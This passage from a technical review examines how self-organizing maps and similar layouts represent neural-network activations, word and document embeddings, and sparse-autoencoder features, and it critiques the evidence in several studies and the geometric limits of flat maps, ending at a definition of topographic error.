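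Using one layout makes the states comparable, but it favours the last state. Neurons that formed a clear group early in training and later separated would look scattered in the early maps. The maps therefore show when the final arrangement appeared, but could miss an earlier one.

Krug and colleagues caution that their technique does not by itself explain a network's representations or decisions. A person still has to find out what each region of a map responds to. The maps' resemblance to brain scans can also mislead people. Krug noticed that neuroscientists tended to connect regions of the maps with real brain areas, although positions on the maps do not correspond to places in the brain.

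### A picture of every neuron in a language model

*Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models* (Nordfors, November 2026) contains a much larger picture, of all 1.1 million neurons in the feed-forward blocks of Qwen3.8-27B, a language model with 64 layers. In the picture, each layer is a column of 17,408 neurons. A neuron's colour depends on how much of its activity relates to language (such as English or Chinese), to topic (such as ecology), or to what Nordfors calls an archetype, a pattern of relationships that occurs in many fields, such as a tipping point.

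The columns have smooth bands of colour because Nordfors sorted the neurons in each layer by hue. Sorting random colours would also produce smooth bands, so the order within a layer isn't evidence of how the model is organised. Krug and colleagues at least had to fit many neurons with different profiles into two dimensions, which is harder than sorting a list of hues.

The differences between layers are not imposed in this way. Nordfors describes a "sandwich", with language strongest in the first and last layers, archetypes in the middle and topics in between. It appeared in all 30 models Nordfors mapped, although in the Gemma 4 models it was confined to the first layers. Nordfors also followed OLMo-2-7B through training and found that the archetype band had formed by 51 billion of the 3,896 billion tokens.

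The sandwich is hard to evaluate because Nordfors does not describe how the maps were built, so readers can't check how a neuron got its shares of archetype, topic and language. Each colour is scaled to its own strongest neurons, so a bright archetype band does not mean archetypes account for more activity than topics. Since Nordfors fitted only these three categories, a neuron that mainly tracks grammar or tone has no colour of its own.

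### What happens when the neurons are silenced

Nordfors also tested whether the model needs these neurons, which a picture cannot show. Nordfors gave the model a short text and asked it to name the text's relationship pattern and subject. Nordfors then repeated the task with the activations of one archetype's neurons set to zero in every layer, for every token of the text and the answer. Each archetype had 40,000 to 53,000 neurons, about 4% of the total. As a control, Nordfors zeroed at least as many randomly chosen neurons in every layer.

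One text describes a legislature that gets stuck as its parties drift apart. The unmodified model labeled the pattern a "jamming transition" and the subject political science. Without the tipping-point neurons, it labeled the pattern a "metaphorical analogy" but still labeled the subject political science. Without the politics neurons, it gave a similar pattern, a "glass transition", but labeled the subject the physics of amorphous solids.

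Nordfors presents 14 texts covering four archetypes, and in each the model lost the pattern but kept the subject. Silencing random neurons changed neither answer. In the ten English texts of the appendix, silencing a different archetype's neurons left the pattern intact. This is the stricter control, because those neurons were also chosen for their large contributions, while random neurons may have little effect in any text.

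However, Nordfors wrote texts for the test, ran it on all of them, and then chose these 14 from the cases that worked. On most texts, silencing the archetype's neurons removed the pattern and silencing random neurons did not, but it was "less common" for the subject to survive as well. Nordfors gives no rates and says the study does not measure how often or how strongly the effect occurs.

The selection matters most for the claim that the model represents archetypes separately from topics. If silencing changed the pattern in 80% of texts and, independently, the subject in 70%, then 24% of texts would still lose the pattern but keep the subject. About 58 texts would therefore be enough to find 14 such cases.

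Nordfors borrowed the design from neuropsychology, where a double dissociation means that one injury impairs ability A but not B and another impairs B but not A. Researchers often take this as strong evidence of separate mechanisms. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes a neural network with a single mechanism that also produced apparent double dissociations. These were the extremes of ordinary variation in its performance. Nordfors's controls make it unlikely that the patterns were lost purely by chance, but Nordfors reports the reverse test, silencing a topic, for only two texts.

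Some of the patterns counted as lost are also debatable. Whether a pattern counted as lost depended on an automatic comparison with the average of each group of answers. For a text about competing preprint servers, the answer changed from "network effects" to "self-feeding loop", which means much the same. For a text about collapsing ecosystems, the silenced model's output gave the subject as "Ecological Nonsense" and criticized made-up terms. Nordfors counts the subject as kept, but the model seems to have lost more than one pattern.

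Nordfors has released the neuron sets, texts and code, so other researchers can count how often silencing removes the pattern, the subject, both or neither.

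## What do maps of words, texts and learned features show?

People made self-organizing maps (SOMs) of words long before large language models existed. A SOM takes vectors as input, so each word must first be converted into one. Spelling is a poor basis for these vectors, since "cat" and "car" are spelled almost alike while "car" and "automobile" are not. Early researchers therefore designed the vectors themselves, and part of the order on their maps came from those designs. Learned embeddings have mostly replaced hand-designed vectors, but a map still depends heavily on what its vectors describe.

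### Words and documents before modern embeddings

In 1989, Helge Ritter and Teuvo Kohonen trained "semantic maps" in two simulations. One used the names of 16 animals, each with 13 yes-or-no attributes such as being small, having feathers or liking to hunt. Similar animals ended up near each other, with the birds in one part of the map.

The table of attributes already contained that order. If a hen is small, two-legged and feathered, and a dove is all of these and also flies, they differ in one attribute and are at distance 1. A cow that is big, four-legged, hairy and hoofed differs from the hen in seven attributes, so their distance is √7 ≈ 2.6. Choosing colour, price and lifespan as the attributes instead would have produced a different map.

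The other simulation used short artificial sentences made of nouns, verbs and adverbs. The map received an arbitrary code for each word, along with the codes of the words around it. The three word classes separated on the map, although nobody had labelled them. However, a program had generated the sentences from fixed patterns that allowed only certain words in each position, so the map recovered categories already built into them. The simulation did show that context alone can carry this information, which is also the idea behind today's word embeddings.

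Later maps used real text. Honkela's *Comparisons of Self-Organized Word Category Maps* studies how to make good maps of words from the words that appear next to them. *WEBSOM* (Lagus, Honkela and colleagues, 1996) describes a search system built on such maps. Its first SOM groups words by their contexts. The system then counts how many of a document's words fall in each group, and a second SOM arranges the documents by these counts.

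In *Self organization of a massive document collection* (2000), Kohonen, Kaski and colleagues describe a much larger version that maps 6,840,568 patent abstracts onto 1,002,240 units. They dropped the word map, calling its way of grouping words "more or less haphazard". Instead they multiplied each document's word counts by a random matrix, which reduced them from more than 43,000 numbers to 500 while keeping the similarities between documents about the same on average. In smaller tests, documents from the same patent class landed on the same unit more often when the researchers used the random matrix than when they used the word map.

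Kohonen and colleagues gave more weight to words that distinguish the patent classes people had already assigned, so the map's agreement with those classes is not fully independent evidence. Their accuracy score is the purity of the units, which tends to be high when units hold few documents. With 20 equally common classes, random placement would score about 25% if each unit held seven documents, but little more than 5% if units were very full. They used the score only to compare methods, which is reasonable if the maps are the same size.

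Search is a more practical test of document maps. *Text mining with the WEBSOM* reports preliminary results showing that they performed at least comparably with conventional retrieval methods, even without counting any benefit from displaying the map.

### 295 prompts on 100 units

Current text embeddings need no hand-made list of attributes. Soleymanibrojeni, Aydin and colleagues (2025) used them to see how varied their test prompts were for *GENIUS*, a system that turns plain-language requests from chemists and physicists into input files for a program that simulates materials. An OpenAI model converted each of 295 requests into 3,072 numbers, and a SOM arranged the requests on a grid of 10 by 10 units.

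The five units with the most prompts are well separated on the grid, and Soleymanibrojeni and colleagues conclude that the prompts mainly form five semantic clusters. But when they read the prompts, they found two main categories. Some are requests for the program to relax a structure, which means letting its atoms settle into a stable arrangement, and the rest are requests for various single calculations. A k-means analysis supported the division into two.

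Five busy units can easily arise by chance. If 295 prompts landed at random on 100 units, about five units would be empty and about eight would have six or more prompts. If five units were picked at random from this grid, more than half the time no two of them would be neighbours. So we should expect a few separate peaks on the hit map even without clusters.

An average of three prompts per unit is also too few to interpret individual units. If half of all the prompts asked for relaxation, the share in a random group of three would have a standard error of 29 percentage points, compared with about 6 points for a group of 74, roughly the number in a quarter of the map. The map could therefore support a claim about large regions, such as the division into two categories, but not one about a peak on a single unit. By Kohonen's rough guideline of 50 inputs per unit, 295 prompts are enough for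 a map of about six units.

The map's quality scores don't determine the number of clusters either. The topographic error is 0.037, which means the two closest units are neighbours on the grid for all but 11 of the 295 prompts. The map is well ordered by this measure, but a well-ordered map can have any number of clusters, including one.

The quantization error is 0.497, which Soleymanibrojeni and colleagues consider low because two vectors of length 1 can be up to 2 apart. But prompts about one simulation program are unlikely to be anywhere near that far apart. If n vectors of length 1 all have cosine similarity s to one another, each lies at a distance of

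√((1 − s)(n − 1)/n)

from their average. With s = 0.63, groups of three prompts picked at random would be 0.50 from their averages, about as close as the prompts are to their units on the map. The error is impressive only if the prompts are much less alike than that.

### Wikipedia's texts and pictures

*Navigating CLIPedia* (Nickl, 2026) describes CLIPedia, a search engine for Wikipedia that runs on a single computer and has far more data per SOM unit. It contains 30.3 million passages and 2.2 million images, all embedded with OpenCLIP, a model that learned from captioned pictures to give matching texts and images similar vectors. A toroidal SOM of 32 by 32 units divides the collection, and each unit has its own smaller, ring-shaped SOM that divides its items further, producing 32,324 bundles of about 1,000 items each.

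The most obvious division on the large map is between texts and images rather than subjects. One region contains almost only texts, surrounded by a region of almost only images. Researchers already knew of this "modality gap" in CLIP models. A photograph of a bridge and a paragraph about bridges can therefore be far apart on the map, even though OpenCLIP learned to match them.

Search can work despite the gap. If every image vector is shifted by the same distance g, in one direction perpendicular to all the differences in subject, the squared distance between a text and every image grows by g², so the closest image remains the closest. But the distance between two texts doesn't change, so a text's best matching unit will usually represent other texts.

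In Nickl's tests, CLIPedia retrieved up to 94% of the ten closest items, usually in well under a second. This is a good result for a search engine, but it doesn't test the map's layout. CLIPedia compares each query's vector with all 32,324 bundles and opens the most similar ones. Like d'Aquin's concept scores, this method doesn't use the grid, so k-means clusters could do the same job.

Nickl prefers SOMs to standard search indexes partly because people can explore how a SOM orders items. For example, CLIPedia can train a small ring-shaped SOM on the items closest to two chosen topics and show a path of intermediate items from one topic to the other. One could test whether this order helps by asking people to find or connect topics with the SOM and with a shuffled version of it.

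### Maps of medical literature

Maps of medical articles are larger still, though their inputs are not neural embeddings. *Novel sparse matrix algorithm expands the feasible size of a self-organizing map* (Amos, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a map of 33.4 million articles on 350 by 350 units, about 270 articles per unit. Indexers had given each article about nine subject headings from a list of 29,917. Each article's vector has a 1 for each of its headings and a 0 for every other, so the map arranges articles by the indexers' headings rather than by their full text.

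The 2025 work measures memory use and computing time and does not test what the map means. Storing only the positions of the 1s reduced the memory needed for the articles by 59% compared with an earlier method for sparse data, and the most demanding step took about 5% less time.

The map is eventually meant to help experts decide what to teach medical students and doctors. In *Validating the knowledge represented by a self-organizing map*, Amos, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested whether the map organises medical knowledge sensibly by placing on it the references from ten editions of a psychiatry textbook. They ran k-means on the references' grid positions and found six groups, which they named general psychiatry, child psychiatry, social psychiatry, administrative psychiatry, neuropsychiatry and psychoanalytic psychotherapy. Similar groups appeared in the editions from 1967 to 2017, and the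 researchers concluded that the map organises the references coherently.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because k-means would divide the psychiatric part of the map into groups even if the references were spread evenly over it, probably in similar places for each edition. Some of the names also fit their groups loosely. The ten headings that characterise the "psychoanalytic" group include dopamine, norepinephrine and electroconvulsive therapy, which have little to do with psychoanalysis.

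Amos and colleagues acknowledge that the groups don't correspond to diagnoses such as schizophrenia or depression, although the textbook's chapters are largely organised by diagnosis. A stricter test would be to measure how close together references from the same chapter lie on the map, then shuffle the chapter labels among the references and measure again. If references from the same chapter lie much closer together with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, the map reflects the textbook's organisation.

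Skupin, Biberstine and Börner (2013), in *Visualizing the Topical Structure of the Medical Sciences*, tested how people read an earlier map of this kind, with 2.1 million articles on 75,625 units. They gave ten experts from medicine and other fields a poster-sized print and about half an hour to mark areas of science on it. Nine marked roughly the same area and labelled it genetics or something similar, but the experts' other areas and labels differed considerably. The experts were reading subject headings printed on the map, so their agreement shows that people can find a large topic from the labels, not that individual articles are in the right places.

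Skupin and colleagues advise caution about where individual articles appear on the map. More than 50,000 articles had only one subject heading, so a different choice by one indexer could move such an article to an entirely different part of the map.

The printed labels also confused some of the experts at first, because the same heading could appear in several places. "Molecular Sequence Data" is the leading heading in 20 separate patches, and articles with both "Food Habits" and "Schools" among their headings fall mainly into three regions. This repetition is useful because researchers use the same method, or study the same topic, for quite different purposes.

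### Why "crane" needs more than one place

A heading can appear in 20 places because the map's items are articles, and many articles share a heading. On a map of words, each word has only one place. The word "crane" is similar to "heron" because both name birds, and to "forklift" because both name machines that lift things. If "heron" and "forklift" are ten steps apart on the map, the distances from "crane" to the two words must add up to at least ten, because a route through "crane" can't be shorter than the direct route. So if "crane" is one step from "heron", it is at least nine from "forklift". If it is halfway between them, it is five steps from each, which isn't close to either.

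Moving "heron" and "forklift" together would let "crane" sit near both, but it would wrongly suggest that herons are like forklifts. The other birds and machines would then either have to move too or no longer be near "heron" and "forklift".

Flat maps have other limits too, but this problem arises in any number of dimensions, because straight-line distances always follow the same rule about routes. Suppose the first two coordinates of a word vector measure how often the word concerns birds and machines, and the third measures something else. "Heron" is at (10, 0, 0) and "forklift" is at (0, 10, 0). If people use "crane" equally often in both senses, its average vector is (5, 5, 0), which is 7.1 from each. A vague word such as "thing", at (3, 3, 1), is only 3 from "crane", so it is closer than either of them, although it means neither a bird nor a machine.

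Modern language models solve much of the problem by giving each occurrence of a word its own vector. A hit map of sentences about both kinds of crane could then have two separate patches, like the repeated headings on the medical map.

### Maps of features from sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a language model's activation vectors from a much longer list of numbers, most of which must be zero for any one input. People call each number a feature, and many features respond to something recognisable, such as keyboard shortcuts or the ends of sentences. Several features can be active at once, so a word in context can be similar to different things for different reasons.

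Some autoencoders have millions of features, too many to inspect one by one. In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) present Concept Explorer, a tool that arranges features on a map. They tried it on 36,864 features from a small language model, SmolLM2. For each feature, they collected the 16 passages that activated it most strongly, and GPT-5 mini wrote a short description of what the passages had in common. Another model turned the descriptions into embeddings, and a method based on UMAP, rather than a SOM, laid these out at several levels of detail.

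Two features are therefore close on this map if their descriptions are similar, whether or not the features are active together. A feature for full stops in poems and one for full stops in legal texts could have nearly identical descriptions, even though the two features are never active in the same text. Conversely, a feature for French and one for recipes might both be active throughout a French cookbook but be far apart on the map.

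The wording of the descriptions can also affect the layout. Marcílio-Jr and Eler instructed GPT-5 mini to begin every description with the same phrase, which probably makes the embeddings more alike. Many of the descriptions in one category also mention "short tokens" or "labels", so features could end up near each other partly because GPT-5 mini tends to reuse these expressions.

Features can have the same problem as "crane". According to its description, feature 11714 responds to file extensions and programming commands, to abbreviations, and to words such as "eyes", "dry" and "nasal". It has one position on the map and belongs to a category called "Programming, glyphs, and emojis", so someone looking for features related to medicine could easily miss it.

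In one example of the tool's use, Marcílio-Jr and Eler found a rare feature that specialises in dashes and list markers within a cluster of punctuation features. Descriptions are a sensible basis for this kind of browsing, but they are poor evidence of how SmolLM2 organises concepts, because two other models produced the descriptions and the distances between them. Researchers could measure how closely distances on the map are related to how often features are active together.

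Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, studied the feature vectors themselves. A feature's vector is the direction it adds to the rebuilt activation vector when it is active. They grouped features that tend to be active in the same stretches of text and checked whether the features in a group also had similar directions. Features for code and mathematics formed one group, which they called a "lobe" by analogy with the brain. The groups matched the directions far better than they did when the researchers shuffled the group labels among the features.

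This is much better evidence about the language model than a map of descriptions, since both the directions and the activity come from its own activation vectors. But comparing against shuffled labels is a weak test. Sparse autoencoders can learn several near-copies of one feature, which have similar directions and are active in similar texts. Even without large lobes, these copies would make the real groups fit the directions better than shuffled ones. Merging the near-copies before the comparison would show how much of the match remains.

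## What is lost or distorted when activations are put on a flat grid?

The word "crane" would be hard to place on a map no matter how many dimensions the map had. Other faults arise because a map is flat, because it has a limited number of units, or because of how a SOM is trained.

### Ten equally different classes

Suppose a layer has ten neurons, and each has an activation of 10 for a different class of photograph and 0 for the other nine classes. The activations for any two classes are then 14.1 apart, so no two classes are more alike than any other two. A flat map can't show this, because at most three points in a plane can all be equally far apart.

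Among any four points in a plane, the largest distance between two points is at least √2 ≈ 1.41 times the smallest, because three of the points always form an angle of at least 90 degrees. If the four points are the corners of a quadrilateral, its angles add up to 360 degrees, so they can't all be smaller than 90. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, the three angles around it add up to 360 degrees, so at least one is 120 or more. In a triangle with an angle of at least 90 degrees, the side opposite that angle is at least √2 times as long as the shorter of the other two sides.

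The smallest possible ratio rises with the number of points:

| Points | Largest distance ÷ smallest | Best arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | Equilateral triangle |
| 4 | 1.41 | Square |
| 5 | 1.62 | Regular pentagon |
| 6 | 1.90 | Regular pentagon and its centre |
| 7 | 2 | Regular hexagon and its centre |
| 8 | 2.25 | Regular heptagon and its centre |

For nine or more points, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists only numerical candidates for the arrangement with the lowest ratio of largest to smallest distance. But any ten points include eight, whose ratio is at least 2.25, so the ratio for ten can't be lower than that. For large numbers of points, the best arrangements resemble coins packed on a table, and the ratio is roughly 1.05 times the square root of the number of points. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the ratio is about 33.

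On any flat map of the ten classes, some pair must be at least 2.25 times as far apart as another pair. A reader would probably conclude that the closer pair has more in common. If the SOM starts from random codebook vectors, a second run could well put a different pair of classes side by side.

### How many dimensions do the data fill?

Activation vectors don't necessarily spread out in every direction. The intrinsic dimension of a cloud of points is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point in it. For example, if a network processes photographs of a cup taken from different heights and at different brightness levels, the activation vectors might all lie on a curved sheet in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Two numbers, height and brightness, would locate any photograph on the sheet, so the intrinsic dimension would be 2.

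A SOM can suit data like these because its codebook vectors can follow a curved sheet, whereas principal component analysis can only fit a flat plane. The textbook chapter *Mathematical Analysis of Kohonen’s Model* describes the SOM as a generalisation of principal component analysis.

You can estimate the intrinsic dimension by counting the points within a small distance of a given point, then doubling the distance and counting again. On a line the count doubles, on a sheet it grows fourfold, and in a ten-dimensional cloud it grows 1,024-fold. The area around a point on a map only grows fourfold, so most of the neighbours from a ten-dimensional cloud have to be placed outside that area.

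Counting principal components gives a cruder estimate. The count can be much too high, because a thin wire that winds through 100 dimensions may need 100 components although its intrinsic dimension is 1. It can also be misleadingly low, as in the layers where Holmström and colleagues found no usable information about language in the two dominant components. The component counts in *Model Internal Sleuthing* therefore don't establish a layer's intrinsic dimension, but ordinary photographs and sentences probably vary in more than two ways.

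### What sharing a unit hides

An input's position on a SOM is its best-matching unit (BMU). *Mathematical Analysis of Kohonen's Model* gives the resulting limit of log₂ N bits on the information that N codebook vectors can convey about an input. A map of 400 units therefore conveys at most 8.6 bits, and less if some units are the BMU for more inputs than others.

A 400-unit map like Lee and Vijayan's has too few units to give each of 1,000 classes its own. If the classes are equally common, someone who knows only a photograph's best-matching unit can name its class correctly at most 40% of the time, however well the layer itself separates the classes. On Doshi and Konkle's map, an average of 125 photographs share each unit, and a hit map shows no difference between photographs on the same unit.

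Adding units helps much less in many dimensions than in two. *Theoretical Aspects of the SOM Algorithm* (Cottrell, Fort and Pagès, 2007) states that, with the best possible placement of n codebook vectors, the average squared distance from an input to the nearest one falls in proportion to n^(−2/d), where d is the number of dimensions the data fill. Halving the typical distance takes 4 times as many units in two dimensions, 1,024 times as many in ten and about a million times as many in twenty. Going from 400 to 1,600 units would halve the distance in two dimensions but reduce it by only 13% in ten. A SOM does somewhat worse than the best possible placement because it also has to keep neighbouring units similar.

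### Folds and invisible dimensions

When the data fill more dimensions than the grid has, the sheet of codebook vectors can stay flat and ignore the extra dimensions, or fold to reach into them. *Mathematical Analysis of Kohonen's Model* works out which will happen in the simple case of a square grid fitted to points spread evenly through a box. The box has the same length and width as the grid, if the spacing between neighbouring units counts as 1, and a smaller height.

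With a grid of 40 by 40 units and a box 10 high, the sheet stayed nearly flat, halfway up the box. Inputs directly above one another had the same best-matching unit, so the map did not show their difference in height. When the box was 14 high, the sheet buckled into folds that reached up and down. In theory, folding starts when the height exceeds about four times the neighbourhood radius, because a wide neighbourhood averages over inputs from all heights, which keeps the sheet flat. The first folds repeat about every 4.4 radii.

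When the sheet folds, one kind of input can appear in several separate patches on the map, as similar neurons did on Krug and colleagues' SOM. The component plane of the folded dimension shows stripes because the sheet rises and falls repeatedly along it.

The radius shrinks during training, and the critical height shrinks with it, so a sheet that starts out flat can fold later. The sheet stays flat up to a height of about 20 at a radius of 5, and up to about 8 at a radius of 2.

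A dimension that stays below the critical height is invisible on the map, and there can be many such dimensions, because in this theory each one's threshold is independent of the others. Suppose the grid has 40 by 40 units and a radius of 2, and the data also vary over a range of 8 in each of 100 further dimensions. Each range is just below the critical height of 8.1, so the sheet can stay flat, yet together these dimensions hold two thirds of the variance. Real activation vectors don't fill a box evenly, so these thresholds are only a rough guide, but a concept that doesn't show up on a map may well be present in the layer.

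A three-dimensional grid could follow one more dimension of the data without folding, but Guérin and colleagues note that such maps are harder to read. They are also coarser, because 400 units give 20 per side in two dimensions but only about 7 in three.

### Twists that training leaves behind

A map can be twisted even when the data are flat. Another chapter of the same textbook, *Kohonen's Network for Modeling the Auditory Cortex of a Bat*, shows two square grids fitted to points spread evenly over a square. The lines joining neighbouring codebook vectors form a neat net in one grid, but in the other, where training began with too small a radius, some of them still cross at the end of training.

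A grid can twist during training, so that its left half settles the right way up and its right half settles upside down. Two similar inputs from the top middle of the data can then land far apart, one at the top of the left half and the other at the bottom of the right half. As with a fold, a wide neighbourhood early in training can often undo a twist, but a narrow one may leave it in place. Starting the units on the plane of the first two principal components also makes a twist less likely.

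There is no general proof that a SOM will become ordered. Cottrell and colleagues report a complete analysis only for a row of units and one-dimensional data. In *Self-organizing maps*, Erwin, Obermayer and Schulten (1992) proved that such a row eventually becomes ordered if the neighbourhood function falls steadily with distance and the learning rate stays constant. But for some shapes of the function, stable disordered arrangements can trap a map for many steps. In more dimensions, and with a continuous range of inputs, Cottrell and colleagues say that training can leave any set of ordered maps.

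### Units in empty space, and steps of unequal length

Some units on a map may represent nothing in the data. Ritter and Schulten (1986), in *On the Stationary State of Kohonen's Self-Organizing Sensory Mapping*, simulated a 30-by-30-unit map of touch for a hand with a thumb and three fingers. Every input was a point on the skin. After 20,000 steps, each finger had its own solid region on the map. The bands of units between these regions had codebook vectors in the gaps between the fingers, where there was no skin.

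These interpolating units arise because a unit between two clusters moves towards the inputs of both. If the clusters are at 0 and 10 and influence the unit equally, its codebook vector ends up near 5. Such a unit is blank or nearly blank on a hit map, but other displays can make it look meaningful. If someone generated a picture for it by gradient ascent, as Doshi and Konkle did for their units, the picture might blend two kinds of object that no photograph combines.

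Where there are few or no units in a gap, the map has the opposite fault and hides the gap. Suppose five units in a row have the codebook values 0, 0.1, 0.2, 10 and 10.1. The third and fourth units are 98 times as far apart as the second and third, but both pairs are one step apart on the grid. The number of steps between a dog region and a cat region is therefore a poor guide to how differently the layer responds to dogs and cats. A U-matrix shows these differences in distance, but a hit map doesn't.

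### Edges

A unit at the edge of the grid has no neighbours on its outer side, so the neighbourhood function pulls its codebook vector inwards. Suppose three units in a row represent data spread evenly from 0 to 1. Without the neighbourhood function, the codebook values settle at 0.17, 0.50 and 0.83, and each unit is the BMU for a third of the inputs.

If each unit also averages in the inputs of its direct neighbours at half weight, as in a batch SOM, the outer units settle at 0.26 and 0.74. Each is the BMU of 38% of the inputs, which leaves 24% for the middle unit. A hit map would therefore show more inputs at the edges even though the data are evenly spread. The most extreme inputs also share units with fairly ordinary ones.

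Joining a grid's opposite edges to form a torus removes the edges but can create folds. For example, a ring of units fitted to points along a straight line has to run out along the line and back. Units on opposite sides of the ring can represent nearly the same inputs, so one group of inputs may appear in two places on the map.

### Why a large region is not necessarily an important one

A region of a map can be large because many inputs belong to it or because its inputs vary a lot. Ritter and Schulten worked out how these two influences combine for a row of units and one-dimensional data. They found that the density of units, called the magnification, is proportional to the density of the data raised to the power 2/3.

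The exponent comes from balancing the pulls on a unit. Let w(r) be the codebook value at grid position r, let P be the density of the data there, and let primes stand for rates of change along the grid. An input whose BMU is q steps away pulls the unit by roughly

q w′ + ½ q² w″

and the number of such inputs is roughly

P w′ + q (P w′)′

Multiply the two expressions and add up over a narrow, symmetric neighbourhood. The terms with odd powers of q cancel, because there are as many units on one side as on the other. Training comes to rest when what remains is zero:

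w′ (P w′)′ + ½ P w′ w″ = 0

Dividing by P w′² gives P′/P = −(3/2) w″/w′, so w′ is proportional to P^(−2/3). Since w′ is the spacing between codebook values, the density of units is 1/w′, which is proportional to P^(2/3).

Where the data are 8 times as dense, the units are therefore packed 8^(2/3) = 4 times as densely. If the two stretches are equally long, the denser one has 89% of the inputs but only 80% of the units. Ritter and Schulten checked the rule on 1,000 units, with data whose density rose steadily from 0 at one end. They started the units at a density proportional to the data's, and after 100,000 steps the units had moved to the arrangement that the 2/3 power predicts.

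The number of units a group gets also depends on how widely its inputs are spread. If a group has a share p of the inputs, spread evenly over a length L, its number of units is proportional to p^(2/3) L^(1/3). If two groups have equally many inputs but one is spread over 8 times the length, it gets twice as many units.

*Kohonen's Network for Modeling the Auditory Cortex of a Bat* applies the rule to a bat that hunts by sonar. In the model, 75% of the sounds are echoes in a narrow band around 61 kHz, and the rest are noise spread evenly from 20 to 100 kHz. Under the rule, the echoes should take up about 39% of the map, or 19 to 20 of its 50 units, and a simulation gave nearly the same result. The echoes therefore get far more of the map than their roughly 2.5% share of the frequency range, but far less than their 75% share of the sounds.

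The area of a region depends partly on which inputs the researcher supplies, and it does not measure importance or simple frequency. When Ritter and Schulten stopped all inputs from the middle finger of their simulated hand, the units that had represented it gradually came to represent the neighbouring fingers and the palm. Similarly, adding photographs of dogs would tend to enlarge the dog region of a map even if the network stayed the same.

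The 2/3 power holds only under fairly strict conditions:

- The map must already be ordered and free of folds.
- It must have many units, with codebook vectors that change gradually along the grid.
- The neighbourhood must be narrow compared with the map.
- The grid and the data must have the same number of dimensions.

In two dimensions, the rule still works if the data fill a rectangle and their two coordinates vary independently. In another special case, area is proportional to frequency, but Ritter and Schulten found no general formula. The exponent also changes if the neighbourhood disappears completely, falling in one dimension to 1/3, the value that minimises the average squared quantization error according to *Controlling the Magnification Factor of Self-Organizing Feature Maps*. Activation vectors on a flat grid usually violate at least the last condition in the list, so a simple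 power law cannot correct the areas of such a map.

Some SOM variants let the researcher choose the exponent. With an exponent of 1, every unit is the BMU for about the same number of inputs, so the choice of BMU conveys as much information as possible. *Controlling the Magnification Factor of Self-Organizing Feature Maps* achieves this by adapting the step size locally. *Winner-Relaxing Self-Organizing Maps* describes another variant that can set the exponent anywhere from 1/2 to 1 for one-dimensional data.

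### Does training minimise anything?

K-means minimises the average squared distance from the inputs to their nearest centres. In general, the standard SOM rule has no energy function, meaning a single quantity that training steadily lowers. Erwin and colleagues proved this for a very simple case, a row of units with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the units' average movements all led downhill on one energy function, their effects on each other would be symmetrical. Moving unit A slightly would change the pull on unit B by as much as moving B would change the pull on A. Erwin and colleagues tested a more general version of this condition and found that the SOM rule does not meet it. They could only describe training with a separate energy function for each unit. Because the units affect one another, lowering one of these functions can raise another.

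The difficulty comes from the borders where inputs switch from one BMU to another. Suppose three units in a row have the codebook values 0, 1 and 3, and the BMU's direct neighbours move half as strongly as the BMU. A natural loss for an input is the weighted average of its squared distances to the units that move. An input at 0.5 is equally close to the first two units. Its loss is 0.25 if the first is the BMU, but 1.75 if the second is, because the third unit then moves as well.

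When a codebook vector moves, the border moves too, and some inputs switch from one BMU's loss to the other's. The SOM update rule does not account for these jumps in loss. K-means avoids this problem because only the BMU moves, and an input on the border is equally far from both candidates, so its loss does not jump when it switches.

Without an energy function, a researcher can't run a SOM ten times and keep the run with the lowest energy, or use the energy to check whether training has got stuck, and has to use other scores instead. This may matter little in practice for a map that is already well ordered. Erwin and colleagues found that the final map very nearly minimises the total of the cost described above, and that the approximation fails mainly for disordered maps and steep neighbourhood functions.

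They also point out that an energy function does exist when the inputs are a finite set, as any real collection of activation vectors is. *Self Organizing Map algorithm and distortion measure* (2008) argues that this explains little, because the energy still jumps whenever an input changes its BMU. In one example, the minimum always lies at such a jump, so the smooth slopes between jumps don't account for where training ends up.

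Heskes proposed choosing the unit with the lowest weighted cost instead of the nearest unit. In the example with three units, an input at 0.9 is closest to the second unit, but the cost is 0.54 if the first unit wins and 1.31 if the second does, so the first becomes the BMU. With this change, training does lower a single energy function. *A Rigorous Link Between Self-Organizing Maps and Gaussian Mixture Models* (2020) notes that the two rules agree once the radius is very small, because neighbours then contribute almost nothing to the cost.

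Heskes's rule takes more computing than an ordinary search for BMUs. Ubukata, Notsu and Honda (2026) explain in *Self-Organizing Maps with Optimized Latent Positions* that the number of terms in a direct calculation grows with the square of the number of units. For 50,000 photographs and 400 units, that is 8 billion terms per round, compared with 20 million distances in the ordinary search. Heskes later found a shortcut that avoids most of the extra work.

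Ubukata and colleagues propose SOM-OLP, which also has an energy function but lets each input lie anywhere on the map, including between units. It divides each input among several units, giving more weight to units whose codebook vectors are close to the input and whose grid positions are close to the input's current position on the map. It then moves the input's map position to the weighted average of the units' positions. Repeating these steps never raises the energy. Two inputs that would have shared a BMU can appear in different places, which restores some of the detail that an ordinary SOM hides.

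On points from a saddle-shaped surface, with 256 units, SOM-OLP scored 0.9986 and a batch SOM scored 0.9945 on a measure of whether neighbours on the map were neighbours in the data. SOM-OLP's quantization error was slightly larger, at 0.0102 compared with 0.0089. SOM-OLP had the best average rank across 16 benchmark data sets.

The saddle is an easy test because its surface is two-dimensional and the batch SOM was already close to perfect on it. For data with more dimensions, an energy function gives training a clear quantity to minimize, but the sheet with the lowest energy may still be folded.

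## How can a reader test whether a map is faithful?

Without an energy function to measure a map's quality, researchers use scores that each detect only some of its possible faults. Most of these scores are hard to interpret without knowing what a random map would get.

### Distance to the units and order on the grid

The quantization error (QE) is the average distance from each of N inputs x to the codebook vector w of its best matching unit (BMU):

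QE = (1/N) Σ ‖x − w‖

Quantization error is large when the units are too few or too far from the data. It doesn't depend on how the units are arranged on the grid, so it can't detect a disordered map. In the speed test by Berthier and colleagues, the three programs had nearly equal quantization errors (5.15, 4.98 and 5.14), although their maps differed greatly in how well they were ordered.

The quantization error has no fixed chance level because it depends on the scale of the data. A reader can compare it with the error of a single unit placed at the mean of all inputs. If a map with 400 units lowers that error by only 10%, the inputs are, on average, nearly as far from their nearest units as from the mean.

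The topographic error (TE) measures order on the grid:

TE = (inputs whose two closest units are not grid neighbours) / N

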